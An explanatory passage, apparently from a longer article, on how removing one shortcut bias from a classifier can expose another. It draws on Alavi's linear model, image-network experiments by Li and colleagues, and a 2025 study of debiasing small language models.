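The fix helps when the background is misleading and hurts when the background is helpful. In the third row, the background had been outweighing the misleading object, so removing the background's influence causes a new error. Alavi proves that a fix causes a new error exactly when the original margin is positive but no larger than the removed shortcut's contribution. The lowest margin still rises, from −3 to −1, and under this model a fix cannot reduce accuracy in the worst-performing group.

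Li and colleagues' results fit that prediction. In all eight comparisons, accuracy rose on images where both shortcuts were misleading but fell on images where only the untreated shortcut was. A developer would therefore call every fix a success if they reported only the worst group, but a failure if they looked only at the untreated shortcut.

Alavi's model is linear, and its guarantees depend on removing a shortcut's influence completely. In simulations that removed it completely, 98.4% of the predicted accuracy losses occurred. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the model still relied somewhat on the treated shortcut, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep image networks also showed the predicted pattern, including gains in the worst group alongside losses in others.

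The same work describes how a developer can stop fixing biases too soon. If the real evidence contributes 3 to the model's score and two shortcuts contribute 2 each, reversing either shortcut lowers the score from 7 to 3 and leaves the answer unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −1 and changes the answer. A developer who stops when no single reversal changes an answer will miss this joint failure. Measuring changes in the score would reveal both shortcuts.

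A fix that uses edited training data can also backfire. Developers often teach a model to ignore a background by replacing it and keeping the original label. If an edit also changes the object, the label becomes wrong and the model learns to rely less on the real evidence. In one of Alavi's simulations, with otherwise perfect data, one such mistake among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst-performing group to zero. Penalizing large weights during training made the model less sensitive to these mistakes.

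In their own method, Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each type of edited image and combined the layers according to which change an image seemed to contain. This reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on ordinary images. But the developer has to know the types of shortcut in advance. *MiMu* (2025), another method for treating several shortcuts, describes the effects of their interactions as unknown.

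Evidence from language models is less direct. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one category of stereotype (race, gender, religion or profession) and measured all four. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, while scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of comparisons.

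This does not mean that stereotyping increased in 31.5% of the comparisons. The score combines stereotyping with coherence:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage on which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with 90% coherence and an S of 60% scores 72. If a fix lowers S to 55% but also lowers coherence to 78%, the score falls to 70.2 even though the model is less biased.

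Many of the interventions also failed in the category they targeted. Attempts to reduce stereotypes about professions lowered the average score for professions by 3.16 points. The results therefore show that these methods often damaged small models, but they don't establish that removing one bias exposed another. The religion category has only 78 items, so a change on one item moves its stereotype percentage by 1.3 points. The study also didn't apply two fixes together, which is necessary to test whether they interact.

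Fixing one bias can cause new errors where it had been counteracting another. To check for this directly, a developer can run the four matched inputs for two biases before and after the fix. The tests should include pairs of biases that favour opposite answers.
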